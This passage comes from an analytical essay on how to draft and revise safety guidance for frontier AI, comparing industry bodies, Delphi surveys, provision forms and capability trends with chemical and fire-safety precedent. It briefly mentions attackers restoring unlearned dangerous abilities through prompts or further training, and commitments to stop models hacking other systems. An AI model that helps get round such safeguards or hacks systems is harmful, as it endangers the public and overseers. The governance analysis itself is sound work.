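So people in a field that ACM considered too immature for licensing could still agree on a description of the field and revise it. ACM had not opposed such a description in principle, since its 1999 motion supported a core body of knowledge. The two societies disagreed mainly about how people would use the description. Neither the revisions nor ISO's adoption of the guide shows whether programmers who learned from it wrote better software.

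There is also little direct evidence on whether standards for safety-critical software prevent accidents. In 1992 Leveson wrote that researchers had not established the benefits of most software engineering techniques, although some organisations already required them. One example was formal methods, which use mathematics to specify a program and check its design. Leveson wanted to know whether programmers who used formal methods made fewer errors and produced safer programs, and how much training they needed. Only experiments with people could answer these questions, because people have to apply the methods.

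Leveson's paper supports its argument with examples and does not compare accident rates. Comparing them would be difficult because a company that follows a strict standard may also hire better engineers and test more thoroughly. A committee therefore can't cite software standards as proof that early codification works or fails.

Software engineers also neglected some principles that were already well established. Radiation therapy machines normally had hardware interlocks to prevent overdoses, but the designers of the Therac-25 removed them and relied on software. Patients received massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and the manufacturer eventually installed hardware safety devices. A committee could have recommended in 1985 that designers keep the hardware interlocks, regardless of the state of software science.

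### Who should write which part

If only part of a field is ready for guidance, different organisations could cover the ready and unready parts. Roberts and Ziosi, for example, propose leaving "trailing-edge" matters to formal standards bodies and "leading-edge" ones to groups that work faster.

Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. One was to let newer organisations replace the traditional ones, as happened when the Internet Engineering Task Force succeeded with internet standards and ISO did not. But companies needed common internet standards for their products to work together, whereas a developer can sell an unsafe model without agreeing on standards with its competitors. The formal bodies can supply some of the missing incentive because governments and certification schemes already use their work. The other alternative was for ISO to use its accelerated procedures more. Roberts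 and Ziosi think that these would still be too slow and that lighter scrutiny would make it easier for companies to capture the process.

An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. In the eight months from April to December 2026, models went from first completing the UK institute's weakly defended network to solving its hardest one. An ISO committee that began work on a cyber test in April would still have been drafting it in December.

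The study examined only one case, fairness in language models, which supports some conclusions about AI safety better than others. Its finding about how long ISO takes probably applies to dangerous capabilities too, because the time depends on ISO's procedures. Disagreement over values may be less of an obstacle for dangerous capabilities than for fairness. One interviewee said that using an American rule of thumb for discrimination would be illegal in Britain, but governments have no comparable disagreement over whether a chatbot should help someone make a nerve agent. Secrecy may be a greater obstacle than it is for fairness, because evaluators cannot publish every dangerous question.

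The interviews also have limits as evidence. Roberts and Ziosi chose people for the variety of their views, so the sample shows the range of opinion better than how common each opinion is. Some interviewees had a stake in their own institutions' success. Interviews also cannot show whether an early standard prevents more harm than a late one. The study makes the division of labour a reasonable proposal but does not test it.

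The proposal also depends on cooperation that did not yet exist. Links between the formal standards bodies and government AI institutes appeared weak, and interviewees said that several leading developers, including OpenAI, took little part in formal standards work. Someone would also have to decide which matters were settled.

### Sorting practices by what is missing

Ziosi and colleagues offer a way to make that decision in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They sort roughly 40 problems into three classes. Experts lack a scientific or technical consensus on only about a fifth of the problems. In nearly half, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and in about a third, people fail to apply what is already agreed.

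The labels are the authors' judgements, the list is not exhaustive, and a single problem in the first class could matter more than ten in the third. Still, if the labels are roughly right, immature science is the main obstacle in only a minority of cases.

Ziosi and colleagues leave solutions to others, but a committee can turn their classes into a procedure:

1. Express the practice as one narrow question.
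2. Ask whether informed people disagree about the answer. If they do, support research and ask users to report what they tried, without prescribing a method.
3. If they agree, check whether the answer conflicts with the way other safety-critical industries manage risk. If it does, bring in people from both fields and explain in the text which approach should give way.
4. If there is no conflict and companies are simply not doing it, check the evidence for the practice and then write the provision. Agreement alone is not enough, since refineries agreed on the Nelson curves.

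**Machine unlearning**, which developers use to remove a dangerous ability after training, belongs in the first class. Existing methods suppress the ability in most situations, but an attacker can often restore it with clever prompts or further training. Researchers don't yet agree on how to make the removal last. A guide that listed unlearning as a recognised safeguard would encourage developers to count on it. The guide could instead ask any developer that relies on unlearning to report which attacks it tried and how much effort the easiest successful one took.

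**Capability thresholds** fall into the second class. AI developers mostly set thresholds by what a model can do, while other industries define acceptable risk by the harm that could result. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers could all adopt the same threshold and still not know how it compared with the limits for an aircraft or a reactor.

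Adopting the aviation approach unchanged would force developers to invent probabilities, but keeping capability thresholds as they are would leave unstated how much harm is tolerated. A committee could keep the thresholds for now and require each developer to describe the accident or attack its threshold is meant to prevent, estimate the likelihood as a range, and say how much risk it would accept. Outsiders could then challenge the estimate separately from the decision to accept the risk.

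**Independent assessment** is in the third class. Established standards already call for independent review, and the reasons for it don't depend on new theory. Yet in many early AI audits, the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and in some cases could veto publication of negative results. A guide could now require every assessment to disclose who paid for it, who set its scope and who could block its publication. Stronger remedies, such as pooled funding or rotating assessors from a regulator's list, would need an organisation with the authority to run them.

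The closely related question of how much access outside assessors need belongs in the first class. Assessors who see only a model's outputs can miss risks, but access to its training data or internal workings could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model. Experts have not agreed on an answer. A committee that treated "outside assessment" as a single topic would either delay the disclosure rule or prescribe a level of access too soon.

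## Reaching agreement, and what agreement leaves out

A committee can sort practices by the evidence for them and still publish something quite different, because the final text contains only what the members will accept. In AI, developers write much of the guidance on their own conduct.

### Who takes part

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that can show the ability to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, a track record of safety, and a clear intention to contribute. Insurers and universities therefore cannot join. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them hold posts in policy or public affairs. The Forum describes itself as industry-supported, and its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before.

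Outsiders have some influence on the Forum's guidance. Biosafety specialists from outside the member companies joined regular working-group meetings that informed three of its briefs. But the annual report describes no outside review of a draft before publication. By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 briefs and five longer technical reports. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles, so readers can tell that they are provisional.

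Three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* in September 2026. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for US brokers. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

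FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. The three AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They decided to go ahead without federal oversight, and by late September nobody had set out what enforcement powers the authority would have. The companies were still considering candidates for chief executive and hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

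Some competitors object to the proposed standards body. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026).

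Zuckerberg did support a looser agreement. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to outside assessment and an independent board-level committee to review reports on these controls. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

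Amazon and Microsoft have seats on the Forum's board but did not sign, while Nvidia and xAI signed but have no seats. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part in all three efforts, so a reader who sees "industry consensus" in a document should check which companies it covers.

| Effort | Who agrees the text | Who else has a say | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPS's LOPA committee | Specialists from about a dozen firms | Peer reviewers, mostly from other companies, with a few from insurers, research institutes and universities | Book published in 2001 |
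| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers | Outside specialists at some meetings | Has published guidance since 2023 |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not announced | Planned, with launch expected by early 2027 |
| Joint Commitment | Six companies and the White House | Outside assessors of each company | Signed, with no enforcement |

The chemical committee also consisted largely of industry specialists, but it could send its draft to other companies that ran plants and might use the method. The Forum has few such companies to ask, because most Western firms with comparable experience are already members. Its outside reviewers would have to come mainly from institutes, universities and testing organisations, which know less about what happens inside an AI company.

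Testing organisations have begun to write their own guidance. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founders include METR, RAND and SecureBio, published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Evaluators have interests too, since rules that guarantee them access to models also make their work easier.

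### A survey of four groups

A project called Evals-Consensus tried to find out what these groups agree on. It used the Delphi method, in which experts rate proposals anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then rate them again. The experts may converge or settle into a stable disagreement.

A review of published research supplied practices for the experts to rate. Under the coding rules in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), reviewers extracted any statement that recommended a way to design, run, report or follow up an evaluation, or that warned against one. They then grouped similar statements into practices. *Evaluation Cards* describes the result as material for a Delphi process, "not a finalized standard".

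The survey had two rounds and included four groups: academics and civil society, developers, auditors, and government institutes and regulators. The newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the organisers registered their protocol in advance and let people nominate themselves as participants. One author reports that 27 practices passed. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the project published its guidance in June after a public consultation, along with a statement of support signed by individuals and organisations around the world.

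The groups disagreed about how an evaluator should show that a test is ready. Developers favoured piloting, or trying the test on a small scale first, but not readiness checks that outsiders can verify. Both practices are meant to catch a faulty test before anyone relies on it. However, a company can keep a pilot private, and outsiders can find out if it skips a verifiable check. Developers may dislike the scrutiny, or they may think such checks would slow them down or expose confidential test questions. The ratings alone are not enough to tell these motives apart.

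The result of such a survey also depends on the rule for declaring consensus. This one reportedly set its bar at 50 per cent.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round Delphi with 272 experts, used a stricter rule for some of its questions. At least 90 per cent of the answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60 per cent had to fall exactly on it. If 58 of 100 experts chose 4, 34 chose 3 or 5, and eight chose 1 or 2, the question would fail, even though 92 answers were within one point of the median. Rules also differ on when a question closes. In *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), a two-round Delphi on how to report studies of academic publishing, participants did not rate an item again in the second round if it had reached consensus in the first.

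Organisers also have to decide whether to count everyone's votes together or each group's separately. In this invented example, 100 people vote on the two readiness practices.

| Group | Members | Support a pilot | Support a verifiable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics and civil society | 50 | 30 | 45 |
| Developers | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Auditors | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| Institutes and regulators | 20 | 12 | 14 |
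| Total | 100 | 60 | 74 |

Both practices pass if the threshold is 50 per cent of the whole panel, and neither passes if it is 75 per cent. If a practice needs a majority in every group, the pilot passes and the check fails, although the check has more supporters overall. The total also depends on recruitment. If the panel had included 20 academics and 45 developers, with opinions within each group unchanged, support for the check would have fallen from 74 to 53. This matters when people can volunteer, because the balance between groups then depends partly on who hears about the survey and has time for it.

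Even unanimous ratings would not show that a practice works. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that a Delphi study supports only a claim about "expert consensus". It calls reporting agreement as evidence of effectiveness the most common failure in such studies. The 27 practices may well improve evaluations, but someone would have to test them to find out.

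### How a need for agreement changes the text

When every member can block a provision, expensive provisions are the most likely to disappear. Suppose six companies must all accept a text, and each has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a cheap provision and a 30 per cent chance of objecting to a costly one. If they decide independently, the chances that the provisions survive are:

cheap provision: 0.95⁶ ≈ 74 per cent

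costly provision: 0.7⁶ ≈ 12 per cent

If the companies always objected together, the figures would be 95 and 70 per cent. So vetoes remove the most when companies differ in what they can afford. The quality of the evidence affects the result only if it changes somebody's mind.

A text shaped in this way includes provisions for documents, pilots and internal reviews, but no minimum number of trials and no requirement for an outside check. Such gaps can also be honest, because a committee should leave out a number that nobody knows, such as the failure rate of an AI filter. To tell the two kinds of gap apart, a reader can ask whether writing the missing provision would have required new science. Before the Texas City explosion, for example, the petroleum institute would have needed no new science to tell refineries to keep trailers away from dangerous equipment.

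Members who cannot agree can also choose wording that each interprets differently. In May 2025 the Forum published a brief on what its annual report calls an "emerging industry consensus on a core biosafety threshold". Late that year, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed that a threshold should exist but agreed much less about when a model would cross it. Each used a different baseline for the threshold, or none.

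A broad survey can have the same problem. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues found wide agreement among experts about what AI developers should do. In *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, two reviewers valued the study but questioned whether its sample was biased and whether agreement in the abstract would hold once the practices were implemented.

The conditions experts attach to their agreement also tend to get lost. An expert might support a readiness check for tests of agents but not for a short multiple-choice test, and a survey may record this as a plain yes. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) lists the loss of "conditional nuance" among the weaknesses of many consensus methods. In a finished text, adjectives such as "appropriate" and provisions with no stated exceptions are signs of this loss. A drafter can test a provision by giving two members the same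 case and asking each separately whether the company has complied.

Companies with similar interests can agree that a safeguard is sufficient without having confirmed it independently. Developers read one another's policies, and six developers who call a safeguard sufficient all save money if others believe them. In the Forum's list of biological safeguards, an asterisk marks those that appear in every member's framework. That agreement can therefore reflect shared experience, imitation or convenience. A provision affected by this problem typically cites "industry practice" instead of a test result.

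The language of standards can make such agreement seem more authoritative than it is. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *The Standards Metaphor* that describing AI evaluations as standards is useful in some respects but obscures important policy decisions. For example, a choice about how much danger to accept may look like a technical specification.

Secrecy keeps out evidence that might have settled a disagreement. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), which includes accounts from people who work in industry, reports that developers update their internal safety tests using records of how people use their models and red-teaming results, but rarely publish or share these tests. A literature review, like the one that supplied practices to the Delphi survey, would miss a practice that companies use but have never published.

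Some secrecy is justified, particularly in biology. The Forum has proposed three tiers for the results of biological tests, with some made public, some shared with trusted experts and some kept private. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, has convened a working group on biological evaluations whose membership it does not publish. Participants may speak candidly because outsiders cannot attribute remarks to them, but they compare only published methods, in general terms, according to NTI (2026). The group might therefore never discuss a company's most informative failure.

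When finished guidance gives general advice without reporting any failures, sample sizes or worked cases, a reader cannot tell whether the committee saw strong evidence that it had to withhold or saw none.

### The case for including developers

A committee without developers would lose more than it gained. Only a developer can see which attacks people try against its safeguards, which versions fail and how long repairs take. An outsider might recommend a monitoring rule that misses most real attacks, or demand logs that the company's systems cannot produce. Since March 2025 the Forum's members have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another. Such knowledge is scarce outside the companies, and a guide that ignored it would probably be worse.

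Developers also have the money. Hassabis argued that a body to test the most powerful models would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire good specialists and pay for computing. The Forum's $3 million a year would cover little of that. Public money would avoid the conflict of interest that comes with industry funding, but the three companies' experience with the draft executive order suggests that American support for a public body was hard to get in 2026.

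Another argument is that companies are more likely to follow guidance they helped write. This is plausible, since engineers who have argued over a provision understand its purpose and can defend it to their managers. But high compliance is weak evidence for this argument, because companies may have accepted only provisions they already followed. Compliance with provisions that required companies to change their practices would be better evidence. The petroleum institute's rule on portable buildings is one such provision, though the institute wrote it under public pressure from the Chemical Safety Board.

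### Recording what the group did not accept

A committee can include developers and still make their influence visible, most simply by publishing disagreements beside the provisions they concern. The International Network's members did something like this in February 2026, when they listed open questions alongside their areas of consensus. But a list of questions does not show who disagreed or why, and readers need to know both to judge whether an objection was about evidence or cost.

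Organisers can also design a survey to find disagreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used a Policy Delphi, a variant of the method, with 29 European experts. The first round was designed to identify the issues on which they disagreed most, and participants explained their ratings of how feasible, desirable and important each proposal was. Separating feasibility from desirability would have been useful for the readiness checks, because a drafter might be able to fix a check that a developer considers desirable but impractical.

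Publishing dissent may make employees speak less freely if their company's lawyers expect to see their objections in print. A committee can protect them by reporting votes by group, with reasons but no names. This works for a large survey but less well for the Forum, where readers would soon start guessing which company had dissented in a five-to-one vote.

Readers also need to know how good the evidence is, separately from how many people supported a provision. A committee could print a grade beside each one, with the reason. These grades are illustrative:

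| Provision | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the final test items separate from those used for tuning | Strong | Tuning on the same items can inflate the score |
| Run tests of agents with at least two computing budgets | Moderate | The UK institute measured large effects, mostly in tasks such as hacking and programming |
| Use safeguards that fail for different reasons | Strong for the principle, weak for any particular set | The probabilities follow from arithmetic, but nobody has an agreed test of independence for AI safeguards |

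The people who assign the grades should not also negotiate the provisions, or they will bargain over the grades too. A low grade beside the Nelson curves might have led refinery engineers to stay further from the line.

Giving outsiders a vote would do more than asking for their comments, which a committee can ignore. For example, a provision could pass if it had a majority overall and a majority in at least three of the four groups. In the invented survey, the readiness check would then pass despite the developers' opposition. The developers could not block a text alone, but the academics and civil society together could, because they hold half of the 100 votes. Giving each group a quarter of the total weight would remove that veto. The committee would still need facts from the developers, who might leave if they lost often. It could reduce that risk by requiring a written reply to any objection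 from an outvoted group.

Outside voters have to be independent of developers, but many depend on them for access, contracts or grants. The Forum manages a research fund that awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from industry. The same rules would suit people who vote on guidance. Cohere's complaint suggests that smaller developers are also outsiders, and they may suspect that a costly rule exists to protect larger rivals.

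Confidential evidence needs a different arrangement. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors give full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and publish a redacted version. A guidance committee could likewise let two or three independent readers examine the withheld data and publish a short statement of what kind of data they saw, how much there was and whether it supported the provision. The public would have to trust these readers, but could at least tell whether any evidence existed.

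The committee could also publish a list of the provisions it dropped between its first and last drafts, with a one-line reason for each. The list would take an afternoon to compile, and its first entry might be a readiness check that outsiders can verify.

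## Writing provisions that can be corrected later

Some wordings of a provision are much easier to correct than others. If the 1914 boiler code had said only "build boilers safely", engineers could not have learned from an explosion which words to change. The code's actual rule on rivet spacing was easy to check, but it didn't help manufacturers once they began to weld.

### Five forms of provision

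A provision can prescribe a technique, a result or a process, or it can require people to disclose something or justify a decision. The drafter needs different knowledge for each form.

| Form | Example | What someone must know first | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed technique | A minimum distance between rivets | The technique works in nearly every case the text covers | Everyone who complies makes the same mistake |
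| Required result | No more than 0.00001 accidents a year | How to measure the result, and what limit is acceptable | Companies produce a calculation that meets the limit |
| Required process | A HAZOP | The steps help competent people find the problem | People complete the steps and miss the problem |
| Duty to disclose | A statement of who paid for an audit | Which facts would change a reader's decision | Readers get many facts but not the important one |
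| Duty to justify | A safety case | How to tell a good reason from a bad one | Companies write plausible reasons and carry on |

Prescribing a technique requires the most knowledge from the committee and the least from the inspector, who can check rivets with a ruler. A committee can require developers to justify their methods while knowing very little itself, but whoever judges the justifications needs the knowledge the committee lacked. Choosing a looser provision in an immature field therefore passes the gap in knowledge to someone else without filling it.

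### Elicitation in five forms

Suppose a committee wants developers to put enough effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance, before they test whether the model can hack into networks. It could write any of these provisions (the numbers are invented).

| Form | Provision | After the next generation of models |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Use the prompt in this guide and allow 10 million tokens per task | Probably out of date |
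| Result | Raise the budget until doubling it adds less than two percentage points to the score | Still clear, but perhaps impossible or too easy to meet |
| Process | Tune on separate items, then give a second team a week to raise the score. Repeat for each model | Still useful |
| Disclosure | Report the prompts, tools, budgets and settings tried, including those discarded | Still useful, but the list may omit something new |
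| Justification | Explain why a well-funded attacker could not get much more out of the model | Still useful if the reviewers keep up |

The technique is the part of a provision most likely to become outdated because it depends on how current models work. A developer who kept to 10 million tokens would have complied with the provision but missed the further 8 per cent of tasks that models solved with 50 million in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. "At least 10 million" would be safer wording because it would allow developers to use more, although a careless developer would still stop at the minimum.

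The required result looks more durable because it doesn't mention a technique. The committee wants the score to reach the highest level the model is capable of, but nobody can observe that level, so the provision uses a plateau instead. In the institute's tests, the fivefold budget increase was about 2.3 doublings, and each doubling added roughly 3.4 percentage points to the score, so a developer would have had to keep doubling the budget. On a health benchmark where scores levelled off early, a developer would pass almost at once, even if a better prompt or a new tool could have raised the score again.

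The process remains useful because the second team can try methods nobody had thought of when the committee wrote the text. It fails if the team is weak or has no reason to succeed. Paying the team for each point it adds would help, as long as someone checks that the extra points don't come from cheating.

Disclosure lists go out of date less obviously. A list written before models could reason at length would have left out reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now asks evaluators to report it, and to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. Requiring evaluators to report every setting would also cover settings invented later, but it would produce longer reports that fewer people read.

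Some of the Network's provisions require evaluators to justify their choices, including their sampling parameters, which control how random a model's answers are, and whether they leave safeguards on. A reviewer can assess such narrow choices fairly easily, but would find it much harder to assess a developer's claim about what an attacker could achieve, and the developer has an interest in sounding confident.

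The kinds of provision that last longest are also the easiest to satisfy without changing anything. The guidance behind BP's trailers let each company set its own criteria, so new technology could hardly have made it obsolete. A committee can reduce the risk of empty compliance by requiring a process and disclosure, and by adding a specific technique as a minimum that it expects to replace.

### Devices for correction

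A committee can use evidence grades to decide which provisions to re-examine first. Medical guideline panels often use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low and separately rates the strength of the recommendation. Someone has to grade the evidence and regrade it when new studies appear. A company may also treat a low grade as permission to ignore the provision, which is one reason for keeping the two ratings separate.

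A lapse condition names an event that ends a provision or forces the committee to reconsider it. CEN's *Review of European Standards* has similar rules for European standards that copy ISO standards. If ISO confirms the original, the copy counts as confirmed too, and if ISO withdraws the original, CEN's management centre proposes withdrawing the copy. This saves CEN a separate review, but CEN then depends on ISO to notice any fault. The Network's guide relies on a NIST draft but has no rule for changes to that draft.

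A provision with an expiry date lapses even if nobody notices a fault in it. The US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), for example, can issue a tentative interim amendment, which applies only until the next edition of a standard. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked for one in June 2010, four months after an explosion at a power plant under construction in Connecticut. Workers had been clearing debris from new pipes by blowing natural gas through them at about 650 pounds per square inch. The gas ignited and killed six workers, according to the CSB's *Kleen Energy Natural Gas Explosion*.

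NFPA went further and wrote a new provisional standard, NFPA 56, which prohibited the practice. The CSB's *Status change summary Kleen UR2* reports that NFPA finished it in less than 24 weeks, compared with the usual 104, and approved a permanent edition in July 2013. NFPA therefore had to take the same subject through two procedures. With an expiry date, the old text may also lapse before the committee has finished the new one, so a committee should set an expiry date only if it has people and money set aside for the review.

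A clause that permits better methods keeps a guide from holding back the people who know most. NFPA standards commonly allow a method of equivalent or superior quality if the user submits evidence to the authority that enforces the standard. That authority then needs enough expertise to judge the evidence.

Elicitation suits such a clause unusually well, because a method that legitimately gets a higher score from the same model is better for this purpose. Suppose a developer tries both methods on the same 400 items, and the model solves 40 items only with the new method and 20 only with the old one. The new method is ahead by 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 9. That is good evidence of an improvement, but the developer has to pay for two full runs.

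Finally, a committee can keep stable principles in a core text and put the details in an annex that a smaller group can revise. The EU AI Act is similar. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can change that figure through a quicker procedure than passing new legislation. Roberts and Ziosi propose a similar split between institutions.

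The drawback is that a small group could weaken the guide by changing a number that few people notice. Version numbers, which the Network recommends for the tests themselves, would help. In its scheme, a new first digit marks a significant design change and a new last digit marks a bug fix. If an annex used the same scheme, any change that let a developer do less could require a new first digit and a vote of the full committee.

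An elicitation provision that uses all five devices might read:

- **Core text:** Before each test of dangerous capability, a second team must try to raise the model's score, using items that do not count towards the final result. The developer must report what the team tried.
- **Annex, version 1.0.0:** For hacking tests, use at least two budgets, the larger at least 50 million tokens per task. Evidence: moderate.
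- **Better methods:** A developer may use another method after showing that it scores higher on the same items without cheating.
- **Lapse:** The figure of 50 million lapses if a leading model gains more than five percentage points when an evaluator doubles it.
- **Expiry:** The annex expires after 12 months unless the committee renews it.

The lapse condition is five points because the institute's results imply a gain of about 3.4 points per doubling. With a three-point trigger, the figure might lapse on the day of publication. If the figure lapses, the second team still has to do its work.

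### How fast a text ages

A 12-month expiry date would be very short for a formal standard. CEN begins a review five years after publication, or earlier if a committee decides to or a member asks. A review may confirm the old text.

The Frontier Model Forum publishes quickly, but there is little sign that it revises what it has published. In its list of publications to the end of July 2026, each of the 23 briefs and technical reports has a single date, and none is marked as revised. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* was two years old by then. The Forum had since published papers on related subjects, such as testing in several languages, but the list does not show which of the early practices still apply.

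AI models changed a great deal in those two years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report, estimate that the time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes half the time, doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software. After *t* months:

growth in task length = 2^(*t* / 3.6)

| Interval | Months | Growth at this rate |
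|---|---|---|
| Drafting the provisional NFPA 56 | 5.5 | 3 times |
| One year | 12 | 10 times |
| Shortest usual time to write an ISO standard | 18 | 32 times |
| NFPA's usual procedure, or the age of the Forum's brief in July 2026 | 24 | 100 times |
| CEN's interval before a review | 60 | 100,000 times |

The last row mainly shows the danger of extrapolating. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, and 100,000 times that is more than 1,000 years of full-time work. The growth rate has also changed before. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from earlier in 2026, estimated that growth was about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold more recently, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. In November, growth was still about tenfold a year.

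The calculation gives a rough estimate of how long a provision that depends on task length will last. If the longest tasks in a test take ten times as long as the best model's horizon, the horizon will reach that length in about a year. A hundredfold margin would last about two years. Large margins soon require a lot of human work. If the horizon is 27 hours, a tenfold margin requires tasks of 270 hours. One attempt by a skilled person at each of 100 such tasks would take 27,000 hours in total, or more than 13 years of full-time work.

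The doubling time is fairly secure as a description of METR's data. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress at the present rate. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

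The same proportional rise in task length can reflect a large or a small gain in what a model can do, so a tenfold rise does not mean that a model is ten times as capable or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

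AI systems may also improve faster on tests than in actual work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from a general capability index with internal data from two companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

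Guidance on how to use AI in an office may therefore last longer than METR's trend suggests. This applies less to guidance on dangerous capabilities, because the committee writing it has to consider what a model can do with good tools and a large budget. METR's trend also provides little direct evidence about biology, where a model's usefulness may grow at a different rate.

A guide as a whole may have no single lifespan, because its provisions go out of date at different rates. The reason for keeping complete logs is the same for a ten-minute task and a ten-week one, although a person can read a smaller share of the longer logs. A token budget or a list of test tasks, however, may need replacing within months. A committee could give each provision its own review date, with the shortest intervals for provisions that contain a number or name a benchmark.

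### Learning from incidents

Scheduled reviews catch outdated provisions, but a provision can also be wrong from the start, and an accident may reveal the error. After the Connecticut explosion, the CSB investigated independently, published the cause and addressed a recommendation to the organisation that could change the text. The CSB's *The Importance of Industry Safety Guidelines, Codes, and Standards* reports that existing codes did not cover the safe cleaning of fuel gas pipes.

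The CSB noted that the provisional standard appeared less than 18 months after the accident. NFPA could act quickly because the remedy was simple, since workers can clean pipes with air instead of flammable gas. But OSHA said in April 2021 that it did not intend to write a rule on cleaning pipes with flammable gas and would rely on NFPA 56 and a warning letter, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary OSHA (Kleen UR1) CUANRR*.

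Databases can reveal patterns that a single investigation would miss. The European Union's eMARS database, which grew out of a 1982 directive, holds reports of major chemical accidents and some near misses for anyone to search. A committee that has such reports still needs to work out what each incident means for its text. Three of the earlier chemical cases called for different responses:

| What the incident showed | Case | What to change |
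|---|---|---|
| People followed the provision and it failed | Steel cracked below the Nelson curve at Anacortes | The provision itself |
| No provision covered the hazard | More than half of the reactive chemical incidents fell outside the rules | The scope |
| A sound provision existed and people did not follow it | Fuel depots counted the same safeguard twice | Training and checks, before the wording |

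An incident report is therefore much more useful for revision if it records which guidance the organisation was following at the time.

AI developers have begun to share information about incidents, but mostly among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define the scope of their March 2025 information-sharing agreement, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Pooling this information can shorten the wait for evidence. If each of six companies encountered a particular kind of bypass once every two years on average, a single company might go through several generations of models between cases, while the six together would see one about every four months.

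Outsiders can't yet tell how well the agreement works. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" in the first year, but gives no example.

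The agreement also limits what members may do with the information. The brief lists nine permitted uses, including better evaluations, safeguards and safety research. Another is "safety guidance development", which the Forum describes as informing internal policies, governance frameworks and compliance procedures, with no mention of published guidance. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, mentions plans for materials that would be too sensitive to release. Withholding a working attack method is understandable, but as a result six companies may learn lessons that never appear in a public guide.

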